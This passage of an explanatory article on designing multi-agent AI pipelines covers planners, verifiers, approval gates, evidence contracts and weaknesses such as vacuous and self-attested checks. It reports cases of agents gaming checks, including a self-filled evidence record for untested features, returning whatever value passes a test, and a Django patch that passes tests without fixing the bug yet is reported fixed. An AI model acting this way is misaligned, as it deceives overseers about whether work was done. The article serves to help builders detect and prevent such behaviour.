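| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5.6 | 21.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
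| gpt-oss-20b | 17.8 | 17.8 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.6 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The full team beat the solo agent for seven models and lost to it for six. For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the table, the gain was two tasks. The smallest open models scored close to zero in every condition, mostly because they produced malformed tool calls or ran out of context, so their results are weak evidence about teamwork.

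The largest gains probably overstate the benefit of working in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.8% alone and 27.8% in a team, but it also scored 27.8% as a single agent with only the brief. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did better with only the brief than in a full team. A specification is unlikely to make an agent so much worse at a task, so something other than the lack of teammates probably held these models back in the solo condition. The TNI is also useless in such cases because its denominator shrinks to ε.

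Removing the verifier lowered the score for seven models, including the first five in the table, and raised it for five. This is evidence against the claim that verifiers generally do harm. However, Haiku and Sonnet scored so low without a verifier that those scores may have the same kind of cause as the low solo scores.

Dividing the roles also lets a builder use a different model for each. In the experiment with 27 combinations, a team using only Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 22.7% of its 75 runs and cost $39.58. Replacing its planner with Gemini 3 Flash cut the cost by almost half, to $20.52, and raised the pass rate to 26.7%, a difference of only three runs.

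### What gets lost between roles

An executor that can't read the specification depends on what the planner tells it. On average, the planner's messages in TeamBench contained 79% of the specification's critical details, but only 24% appeared in the executor's activity. The 24% is a lower bound, since an executor can satisfy a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, more details seem to be lost after the planner sends its messages than before.

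Agents that work as equals have similar trouble. In *CooperBench*, a 2026 benchmark in which coding agents share a project, their success rate averaged 30% lower when working together than when working alone. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, and they departed from what they had agreed to do. These agents had no planner or verifier, so the result concerns the difficulties of communication rather than the effect of gates.

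Kim and colleagues attribute this drawback to the need to compress what one agent knows into a message for another. A pipeline can avoid much of it by letting the executor read the original specification and the evidence contract instead of a summary. In EviBound, for example, the execution agents see the contract because they vote on it.

The planner can also give less detail. Anthropic told its planner to describe what the software should do and leave out detailed technical instructions, so that a mistake in them would not spread into the code.

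### When to split the roles

In every pipeline, the component that does the work should not also certify it, but this doesn't require a second agent. For the image classifier, a program that reads the metrics file and controls what goes into the report is enough. The harder decision is whether to add a separate planner or a verifier model.

To decide whether to divide the roles, a builder can run a single agent on a sample of real tasks and grade the results with a program. If the agent passes most of them, the builder should keep using a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the threshold is a rough guide.

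Whether a team helps also depends on how easily the task divides. In the same study, a centralized team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which splits into fairly separate parts. On planning tasks where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent is therefore usually the better choice for a long chain of dependent steps, or for work where every agent would need the same information.

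A separate planner is worth trying when a single agent often fails and the specification contains rules that the executor could not work out from the files. It can also help when the planner has its own tool. In five exploratory TeamBench tasks where the planner had an analysis tool, such as a security scanner, full teams averaged 60.6%, compared with 44.9% without the analysis and 36.7% for a single agent.

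A model verifier makes sense only if checking the work is easier than doing it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that a verifier may miss problems when the two are equally hard, and that a loop that doesn't define what verification means gives only an illusion of quality control. The verifier should have explicit criteria and direct access to the evidence, and builders should test it on work with known defects before using it.

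Builders should also revisit the decision when the model changes. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's three-agent harness built a playable game, while a single agent built one that ignored the player's input. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, although it also attempted a much larger program. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do many of the same tasks reliably by itself, and on those the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. A builder who upgrades the model should repeat the single-agent test and remove any role that no longer improves the result, but the agent that does the work should still not be the one that certifies it.

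## Approving the plan before work starts

A verifier checks finished work against the criteria in the planner's contract, so it can't be stricter than those criteria. Suppose the contract for the image classifier requires only a metrics file. An executor that tests the model on ten photographs and logs the result has met the contract, and even a flawless verifier must accept the work. The approval gate checks the contract before work starts, when changing it means editing only a few lines of text.

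### Between goal and contract, and between contract and result

Work can fail because the planner wrote the wrong criteria into the contract or because the executor did not meet them. The verification gate compares the result with the contract. The approval gate has to compare the contract with the user's goal, because no later step checks the work against what the user asked for.

The gap between goal and contract can be large. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source projects and automated tests, in effect the contract, decide whether each fix counts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed a set of human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted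 only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of the refused patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback, so the exact share is weak evidence about current models. A better executor won't necessarily close this gap, because it may only become better at passing the tests.

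A contract can also be too strict and reject sound work. OpenAI notes that open-source projects' tests can be too strict for judging agents because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This error was rarer in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

An approval gate covers the gap between goal and contract only if someone at the gate reads the user's request.

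### An evidence contract for the classifier

Chen's contracts are short structured files that a program can read. Filled in for the image classifier, one might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the verification gate can test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train the classifier and measure its accuracy on 2,000 photographs kept out of training | Nothing directly; the approvers read it |
| Run identifier | The identifier of run 41 | The run exists in MLflow |
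| Metrics | Test accuracy, a decimal from 0 to 1; number of test photographs, a whole number equal to 2,000 | Each metric is in the log and within its range |
| Files | The saved model, the metrics file, the training log and the list of test photographs | Each file is attached to the run |
| Status | Finished | The run ended without an error |

The list of test photographs is an addition to Chen's example. Without it, the only evidence for the figure of 2,000 is the training code's own log. If the planner finalizes the list before training, a program can compare it with the training set and find any photographs that appear in both.

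An accuracy range from 0 to 1 accepts any possible result, while a minimum of 0.9 sets a target that a correctly reported accuracy of 76.2% would miss. The wide range is appropriate when the user wants to know how good the classifier is, and the minimum is appropriate when the user will only deploy a classifier above 90%. The planner should choose between them before training, since a team that has already seen 76.2% will be tempted to lower the minimum.

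The two gates also have to read the same fields. Chen's published schema calls the field "metrics", but the published verification protocol checks metrics only if the contract has a field called "required_metrics". A contract that follows the schema would therefore pass approval, and the verification gate would then skip its metric check. The running code may not have this fault, but a builder should test for it by submitting a result with a missing metric and checking that the verification gate rejects it.

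### EviBound's four tests

The contract then goes through four tests at EviBound's approval gate.

1. **Complete fields.** The run identifier, metrics, files and status must all be present. The planner's first draft, "train the classifier and report good accuracy", fails here because it has none of them.
2. **Checkable criteria.** Every metric needs a type and a range, and every file needs a name. A draft that lists "accuracy" with no range fails.
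3. **No placeholders.** Entries such as "TBD" are grounds for rejection.
4. **Agreement.** All three execution agents must approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7.

All three agents must report a confidence of at least 0.7 for the contract to be approved. A confidence below 0.5 from any agent is a hard veto, which sends the contract back immediately. Since any score below 0.7 already blocks approval, the veto seems to affect only how quickly the contract goes back. The agents can correct a rejected contract at most twice.

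Chen chose 0.7 by trial. Thresholds below 0.6 let weak contracts through and led to more retries, while thresholds above 0.8 blocked valid tasks without improving the results. Chen gives no counts for either effect. A language model generates the score, and nothing shows that an agent reporting 0.7 is right seven times in ten. A builder who uses another model would have to set the threshold again, preferably using contracts whose quality is already known.

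The first three tests check only the contract, and ordinary code could run all of them. They would not have caught the mismatch in the task where the contract listed eight metrics and the training code recorded five, because all eight could have had proper types and ranges. Catching it requires comparing the contract with the code. In EviBound the agents presumably do this, although a program could also search the code for each metric's name.

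### A run identifier before there is a run

EviBound requires an MLflow identifier before anything has run, but MLflow issues one when a run begins. In one of Chen's tasks, an agent wrote that the identifier was still to be generated, and the gate rejected the contract. The agent then revised the contract so that the system would create the identifier during initialization, by opening an empty record in MLflow and copying its identifier into the contract. Once the agents approve, the training code writes its metrics and files to that record.

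The contract now points to one run, so an executor that trains the classifier five times can't pick the best result afterwards and present it as the planned one. But an agent could still enter the identifier of an old, finished run. That identifier would pass the placeholder test because it is concrete, and the verification gate might then find every required file already there. None of Chen's first three tests covers this, so the approval gate should also confirm that the run contains no results.

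The simplest solution is for the harness to open the run and fill in the identifier itself, so that a sound contract cannot fail because an agent entered the wrong one. Under the present rule, placeholder values stopped one of Chen's eight test tasks at the approval gate, although the same task passed verification in a version of the system without that gate.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Requiring three approvals instead of one blocks more good contracts as well as more bad ones. Suppose each approver rejects 10% of good contracts and passes 30% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to approve blocks 27.1% of good contracts (1 − 0.9³) and lets through 2.7% of bad ones (0.3³).

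If the three approvers always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add nothing. The gate then blocks 10% of good contracts and passes 30% of bad ones, as a single approver would.

Real approvers fall somewhere between judging identically and judging independently. A simple model assumes that all three give the same verdict for the same reason in a share *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest. If each approver has a 0.3 chance of passing a bad contract, the chance that all three pass it is 0.3*c* + 0.027(1 − *c*), where *c* equals the correlation between any two approvers' errors.

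| Correlation between approvers' errors | Good contracts blocked | Bad contracts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.39 | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.56 | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 30.0% |

The two middle rows use correlations measured when models judged texts, not when they approved plans. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, or 2.2 in this case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

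The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right more than 90% of the time. Although they came from different companies, the three together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

EviBound's three approvers are less varied than this because they all run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and differ only in their roles. Nobody has measured how often their errors coincide, and the evidence on one model under different prompts is mixed. Hossain and colleagues tested five small open models with two prompt formats each. On one dataset, errors by the same model under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than errors by different models, and on another they were clearly more correlated. But EviBound's approvers share a backbone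 and read the same contract, so they are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, and their combined error rate may be closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

Adding more approvers makes the gate block more good contracts, and five independent approvers would block 41% of them. It is probably better to have few approvers and give each one different evidence. For the classifier, one approver could compare the contract with the training code, another could compare it with the user's request, and a program could check everything that does not need judgement.

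### What code can check in a plan

A plan has properties that a program can test without understanding the task. Afoud and Wu's pilot ran eleven such checks. Nine of them apply to any plan:

- The program can parse the plan, and its length is acceptable.
- No two steps are duplicates, and the plan has a proper final step.
- No step refers to itself, to a later step, or to a step that does not exist. These are three separate checks.
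- Every tool that the plan names exists.
- Every step has a typed completion condition, which states what kind of thing the step must return, such as a person or a number.

The other two apply only to arithmetic questions. They check that the calculation is a single expression and that it covers the numbers in the question.

For the image classifier, these checks would reject a plan that measures accuracy in step 2 using a model that isn't trained until step 3, or a plan that calls a plotting tool that isn't installed. The checks require no model calls, but the plan for finding the navigator's son passed all of them.

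Afoud and Wu's results suggest another check that a program could make. Their agent had twelve steps, so a plan with four subtasks left three for each. This kind of question takes at least three steps (search, read, answer), so one failed search was enough to make a subtask fail. A gate could divide the step budget by the number of subtasks and reject any plan that leaves too few steps to retry a failed search.

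Afoud and Wu also tried using a model judge to check whether the steps would answer the question if each one succeeded. It rejected all five plans, usually on the grounds that nothing ensured two of the things involved were identical. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan could never resolve this objection. After the permitted rewrites, the system stopped planning and treated the question as a single task.

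Rejecting every plan did no harm here. Across the pilot, only 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one in the same comparison. But a judge that rejects everything doesn't help identify which plans are bad. This judge was a small model, with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. Its objection could have been useful as a required step in the plan. If it matters whether X and Y are the same, the plan can include a step that checks this, and a program can confirm that the step is there.

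A more demanding approach is to test the parts of a plan before using them. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that writes a set of specialised agents for each task, with a contract for each agent's inputs and outputs. A program first checks that each agent's code is well formed and starts without errors. A model then simulates the agent on typical inputs and compares the outputs with the contract. If something fails, the system returns to the stage that caused the failure. For example, it searches again if a fact was missing, or divides the task again if a contract was faulty.

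On DROP, a test of reading comprehension that often requires counting or arithmetic, the full system scored 82.7. It scored 79.2 without planning and 75.6 without verification. Each score comes from a single run with GPT-4o-mini. The system also checks outputs during execution, and it is unclear whether Xu and Tai removed those checks too, so the 7.1-point loss without verification can't be attributed to plan approval alone.

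### A planner that writes the tests

The contract for the classifier has one set of criteria for the whole job. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes separate checks for every subtask. The planner breaks the task into a graph of subtasks, names each input and output, and attaches the checks, called verification functions. Some are short Python tests, which must cover output format, correctness and unusual cases. Others are plain-language instructions for a model judge. A subtask passes only if it passes every check. After three failed attempts, the planner draws up a new plan, and the system stops after five rounds of planning.

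One of their examples, from a mathematics olympiad, asks whether there is a value of *x* for which no value of *a* solves this equation:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator, *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4, is zero when *x* is 2 or −2. The executor gave both values as answers. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero, so every value of *a* solves the equation and only 2 is correct. A generic verifier that received only the current step accepted both. VeriMAP's plan passed the original equation to the next step and attached a Python test to it. This exposed the error, and the executor then corrected its answer.

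The main experiment compared VeriMAP with a single ReAct agent and with a similar team whose verifier had no instructions beyond the subtask. In both teams, GPT-4.1 planned and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did the work. The single agent also used GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system got right.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
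| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP came first on all five benchmarks, but its lead over the single agent was sometimes tiny. The four-point lead on BigCodeBench-Hard was three tasks out of 74, and VeriMAP could also replan, which the single agent could not. The comparison between the two teams is more informative because both used the same models and could replan. VeriMAP led by about 12 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks. Without replanning, its lead shrank to 2.7 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 8.4 on Olympiads. Much of the benefit therefore came from using failed checks to trigger and guide a new plan.

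The advantage also depended on the kind of check. On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP scored 10 points below the team with the generic verifier when OpenAI's o3 was the planner, and 14 points below when Claude Sonnet 4 was. Nearly all the checks on that benchmark were in plain language, because it's hard to write a Python test for whether a news article supports an answer.

Xu and colleagues also counted the mistakes that the checks made. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier wrongly passed 71.6% of tasks. Its team solved the other 28.4%, so the verifier apparently approved every wrong program. VeriMAP's checks wrongly passed 23.0% of tasks but also wrongly failed 21.6%, while the generic verifier wrongly failed none. On the olympiad problems, VeriMAP's checks wrongly passed 55.4% of tasks, so they must have approved most of its wrong answers. Writing the tests in advance made verification much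 stricter for code but only slightly stricter for difficult mathematics.

VeriMAP has no approval gate. Nobody checks the planner's tests before the executor starts, so a mistaken test can reject correct work until the planner writes a new plan, and a weak test can pass bad work unnoticed. A builder could add a gate that runs each test on one sample output that should pass and one that should fail. This would catch tests that accept or reject everything, but someone would still have to choose the samples well.

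In Anthropic's coding harness, the generator proposed what it would build in each block of work and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed this proposal to check that it was the right thing to build. The resulting contracts were detailed; the one for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. Anthropic later dropped both the blocks and their separate contracts because Claude Opus 4.6 could handle the whole build in one go. It kept the planner because, without one, the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

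### Registered reports in science

Some scientific journals use a similar approval gate, called a registered report. They review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers find that the plan can answer a worthwhile question, the journal commits at that point to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. After acceptance, researchers may make only minor changes to the plan, with an editor's approval, but they can still add analyses they thought of later.

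The format is meant to counter the tendency to publish successes but not failures. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the format reduces selective publication and false positives. However, researchers choose the format and may prefer it for hypotheses they already doubt, so early review of the plan may not explain the whole difference.

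Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists think there is no effect to find. *Registered reports* analysed a parapsychology journal that tried the format early. In its registered reports, 8.4% of 131 statistical tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in its other papers. The 8.4% is statistically compatible with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone at the usual threshold.

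Writing a plan down without a journal's commitment may also help. *Study preregistration* found that 16% of hypotheses were significant when researchers had registered their plans beforehand, compared with 46.6% when they hadn't. *Preregistration in practice* cites two psychology studies with smaller gaps. In one, 64% of results were positive with preregistration and 79% without, and in the other, 48% and 66%. Both studies grouped registered reports with plans that no journal had reviewed, so we can't tell from them how much the review adds.

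Early approval does not seem to make research worse or less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher for rigour and overall quality, and the ratings for novelty and creativity did not differ.

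None of this evidence concerns AI agents, but pipelines could copy one feature of the format. The journal accepts the study before anyone knows the result, so researchers have less to gain from making the result look better. Similarly, if a contract allows any classifier accuracy from 0 to 1, an agent has less to gain from inflating the figure, because 76.2% completes the task just as well as 94.3%.

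The journal's reviewers, who come from outside the project, also judge whether the plan would answer a question worth asking. EviBound's first three tests do not check this. A pipeline comes closest to this kind of review when the user has to approve the criteria before work starts, as in Isotopes AI's financial-analysis system.

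## Verifying the result before it is reported

When training ends, the verification gate compares the work with the approved contract before anything enters the report. Looking up the evidence is easy to program, but it is harder to ensure that the evidence is genuine, describes the current version of the work, and supports the sentence in the report.

### EviBound's four checks

The verification gate in Chen's system is a short program that runs four checks in order and stops at the first failure.

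1. **The run exists.** The program takes the run identifier from the contract and requests that run from MLflow. If MLflow has no such run, or doesn't respond, the result fails.
2. **The run finished.** Its status in MLflow must be "FINISHED".
3. **Every required file is present.** The program lists the files attached to the run, including those in subfolders, and looks for each one that the contract names.
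4. **The metrics are in range.** If the contract has required metrics, each must appear in the log with a value inside the agreed range.

An MLflow outage therefore blocks the report, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

Suppose the executor trains the image classifier twice, under two contracts that differ only in the run identifier. The logged accuracy is higher for run 42 than for run 41, but it was measured on 200 photographs instead of 2,000, and the training code fails to attach the list of test photographs.

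| Check | Run 41 | Run 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Run exists | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Finished | Finished |
| Files | All four present | List of test photographs missing |
| Metrics | Accuracy 0.762 on 2,000 photographs, both in range | Never checked |
| Verdict | Passed | Failed |

The gate rejects run 42 for the missing file before checking the metrics. Once the executor attaches the list, the gate runs again and finds 200 entries where the contract requires 2,000. A builder could save a round by running all four checks every time and returning all the faults together.

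EviBound sends each kind of failure to a different retry phase. If a file is missing, the agents try to log it again, and if the run didn't finish, they repair the code. If a metric is out of range, they revise the contract, assuming its criteria were too strict or badly specified. This is risky because agents that have seen the result can lower the required minimum so that it passes. It would be safer to report that the metric missed its target and let only the user change the target.

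### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that MLflow holds a finished run with the right file names and numbers in the right ranges. The program never opens the saved model, so an empty file with the right name would pass. Most of Chen's requirements for the eight test tasks are similar. One task requires a picture called summary.png, and a blank picture would satisfy it. Another requires a file with fields for a result, a confidence and a timestamp, but the fields can hold any values.

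The program doesn't recompute the metrics either. Training code might count a photograph as correct whenever the right category is among the model's five best guesses, then log the result as plain accuracy. That number would be too high but still between 0 and 1.

The checks don't cover the report's conclusions either. If the executor adds that the classifier is ready for use in security cameras, that claim is reported along with the accuracy figure, even though nothing in the run supports it.

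A builder can close some of these gaps with stricter checks that examine the contents of the files. But a check can look strict and still let nearly anything through. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe two faults they found in their own software that have this effect.

### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

A check is vacuous if it passes when the files it should examine are missing or empty. An agent can pass such a check on its first attempt by deleting its work.

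In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The gate tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. The agent's prompt forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

Their citation checker, meant to catch invented court cases in legal documents, had a less obvious version of the fault. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a file of known reporters, which are the published series of court decisions. It then scanned the document for citations that matched the pattern and compared each one with the same file.

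The checker passed the invented case *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100, because the abbreviation "F.3d" wasn't in the file. The pattern therefore didn't match the citation, and the checker found nothing to examine. Worse, a made-up citation is more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the file.

Both gates had passed code review. Each condition in the ledger gate was a correct requirement, so a reviewer reading it line by line would find nothing wrong. The fault is applying a condition to every item in a collection without first checking that the collection has any items. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in their catalogue of agent tasks and 14 vacuous tests in their own test suite.

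EviBound can fail in the same way. Its file check covers only the files listed in the contract, so a contract that lists no files would pass. The approval gate rejects such contracts, but a pipeline with only a verification gate would accept them. EviBound also skips its metric check when the contract calls the field "metrics", so those metrics go unchecked.

The check that compares the classifier's test photographs with its training set has the same weakness, because it passes if the list of test photographs is an empty file.

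The remedy is to confirm that the right material is present before testing it. A program should confirm that the list has 2,000 entries before comparing them with the training set. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the ledger gate by recording the original transactions' identifiers and requiring all of them to remain, which also catches an agent that deletes only some rows. A citation checker needs a search pattern that doesn't depend on its list of known reporters. It should mark a citation to an unlisted reporter as unresolved, since the list may be incomplete and the case may be real.

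### Checks answered by the party they check

A check is self-attested if the party being checked supplies the value being tested. The check applies a criterion *Q* to *f*(*s*), a value it reads from the subject *s*. If *s* can determine what *f* returns regardless of whether it has the property the check is meant to establish, a subject can pass without having that property. Requiring the material to exist does not help, because the material does exist and only its value is unreliable.

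*Bounded Loops* gives an example from the software's records, which named the gate that had judged each attempt. According to the documentation, the gate never supplied this name, but the code read it from the gate itself, so a faulty or dishonest gate could have entered another gate's name. The records were in a hash chain, where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that any later alteration is detectable. The chain could not detect a name that was already false when it was recorded. The repair was to use the name that the controlling program already had.

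In another example, an installer's test used a stand-in for the real system that accepted every installation, while many real systems refused the kind the installer attempted. When Bhardwaj and colleagues rewrote the test to check that the installer tried different methods in the right order, five of its seven cases failed. Two AI agents found these faults during an audit, so the examples show that such faults occur in unrelated parts of a program, but not how often.

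Agents sometimes exploit self-attested checks. During the development of a system described in *Nidus* (2026), an agent submitted a complete evidence record for features it had never tested. It had filled in every field itself, naming a "governance-audit" as the witness and giving the status as "passed".

Sometimes the evidence is accurate but concerns the wrong event. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment service that accepted a request before the running program had changed. The service's reply proved only that it had received the request. Their pipeline now also reads the identity and health of the running program from a separate source.

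*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence, which a verifier can check without trusting the agent, from soft evidence, such as the agent's account of its reasoning. Rerunning a test suite and looking up a citation both give hard evidence. The executor's statement that it ran the tests is soft evidence, even if it is stored in a structured file.

### Whether an MLflow record is self-attested

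Chen calls EviBound's verification tamper-resistant because nobody can fake a run identifier without logging to MLflow. This is true, but the executor needs to be able to log to MLflow, so the requirement does not stop it from faking one.

The execution agents write the training code that sends the metrics to MLflow, attaches the files and closes the run. A script that trains nothing could pass all four of EviBound's checks by logging an accuracy of 0.943, attaching four files with the right names and closing the run as finished. The metrics, files and status are therefore self-attested under the definition in *Bounded Loops*. The run identifier is not self-attested, provided that the harness opens the run and enters the identifier in the contract.

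Two other features weaken the claim. After a failed verification, EviBound's agents may log missing files again and recreate the run identifier. This is meant to rescue sound work that somebody forgot to log, but it also lets the agents produce evidence after learning what the gate checks for. Chen also ran the MLflow server locally and stored its records as ordinary files, so an agent with access to those files could change them without going through MLflow.

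Even so, the record helps catch mistakes. If the gate compares the report with the log, it can detect a misreported accuracy, and if the executor forgot to run the training, the log will show no finished run. An executor that makes such careless errors seldom also forges records to match. But in Vaid's experiments with the faulty test, agents returned whatever value would pass the test, so a builder shouldn't rely on the executor to log honestly.

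The solution for the classifier, as for the test logs in TeamBench, is to let the harness keep the record. After training, the harness loads the saved model in an isolated environment, since opening some model files can run code hidden in them. It classifies the 2,000 photographs with a script the executor can't edit and compares the answers with labels the executor has never seen. It then writes the accuracy to a log the executor can read but not change. This takes far less computing than training. The executor still controls the model, which is acceptable because the model is what the user wanted to measure.

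### Evidence from an earlier version

A genuine measurement can also be out of date. Suppose the gate accepts run 41, and the executor then changes the code that resizes photographs. MLflow still holds the accuracy of 76.2%, but that figure was measured with the old code.

Pang and colleagues state the rule that evidence for one version can't prove a claim about another. Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system, which gives every saved state an identifier computed from its contents, so any change produces a new identifier. A gate can store the identifier with each piece of evidence and reject the evidence when the identifier no longer matches the current code.

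In one case at MewDesign, the commercial design product used to test the method, a new change arrived after a person had approved the code and the tests had passed. The workflow cancelled the approval and blocked reuse of the earlier test results. The files and the name of the proposed change could have looked unchanged to a person in a hurry.

Evidence can become outdated even if the code stays the same. *ClaimGarden*, a system for research in molecular biology, links each claim to particular versions of databases and papers, and rechecks the claim when those sources change. A pipeline could do the same for the classifier by storing a fingerprint of the test photographs and their labels, because somebody may correct the labels after the run.

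### Proof-or-Stop's test of a binding review

In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for coding agents that treats an agent's report that its work is tested, reviewed or done as a claim that needs evidence. The work moves to the next stage only if a program can check the evidence and the evidence applies to the current state of the source code. Otherwise the agent has to repair the work, make a weaker claim or stop. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate accepts, so a program with proof in this sense may still be wrong.

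An ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens parts of a system to find out what each contributes, tested the effect of the gate. Some of its 9,240 trials included an injected fault, and the experiment measured how often the loop amplified that fault into a finished product that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The agents could use the visible tests while they worked, and the hidden tests served as a proxy for whether the code was correct.

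| Policy | Injected trials with an amplified fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with a computing budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Loop with an added reviewer | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
| Loop in which the review is a binding gate | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues preregistered their main comparison, between the plain loop and the gated one. The gate improved the result by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5).

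The comparison between the two kinds of review is more interesting for a builder. Both policies had a reviewer, but only one let the agent carry on regardless of the review. According to Proof-or-Stop's project page, they used almost the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If all the trials were independent, a gap of 14 to 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.004). This is the best evidence so far for the enforcement condition in Afoud and Wu's definition of verification.

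However, the trials covered only 24 tasks, with 75 injected trials per task under each policy. Repeated trials of one task tend to fail in the same way, so a few awkward tasks could account for most of the 31 failures, and the *p*-value above is probably too low. All the agents came from one model family. The plain loop also avoided the failure in more than 98% of trials, which leaves little room for a gate to help. The benefit could be much larger on tasks where agents more often write code to suit the visible tests, but nobody has shown this.

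Huang and colleagues also used the pipeline on their own software project, where reviews produced 1,007 findings. Independent reviewers raised 93% of the findings in the "deep set" while the author's own tests were passing. The project had no comparison group, and the people who built the method also ran it.

Stricter checks can leave a system solving fewer problems. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ties every report and review to the exact task, code and version it concerns, and rejects anything that doesn't match. In a test that gave three systems 30 minutes for each of 20 real programming issues, an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20, an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19.

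None of LoopSkill's 19 runs completed its approval procedure in time, although seven had produced a correct fix. Of the 18 issues that allowed a direct comparison, four were solved only by the system with a reviewer and none only by LoopSkill, too few to be sure of a difference. Zhao and colleagues planned a larger experiment but cut it short after seeing interim results, so they treat the findings as exploratory. They suggest moving more of the paperwork from the language model to ordinary code. A builder can do this from the start by having the harness, not the agent, attach version identifiers to the evidence.

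### A passing test with the wrong cause

A test can pass for a reason unrelated to what the user asked for, even when the evidence is current and the executor took no part in recording it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces several such cases, the clearest of which comes from the web framework Django.

Programs often hold output in a temporary store and send it on later. Calling a function named flush sends it immediately. Django had a wrapper around its output whose flush function did nothing, and the task was to make it work. The official test performed these steps:

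1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. Call the wrapper's flush function.
3. Write "OK" to the wrapper.
4. Check that the underlying output has received a flush at some point.

An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, changed the write function to flush after every write but left the wrapper's own flush function unchanged. The test passed because the writes in steps 1 and 3 each produced a flush, and step 4 didn't distinguish these from a flush in step 2. The patch also passed the other official checks Gao had selected, and the agent reported the issue as fixed.

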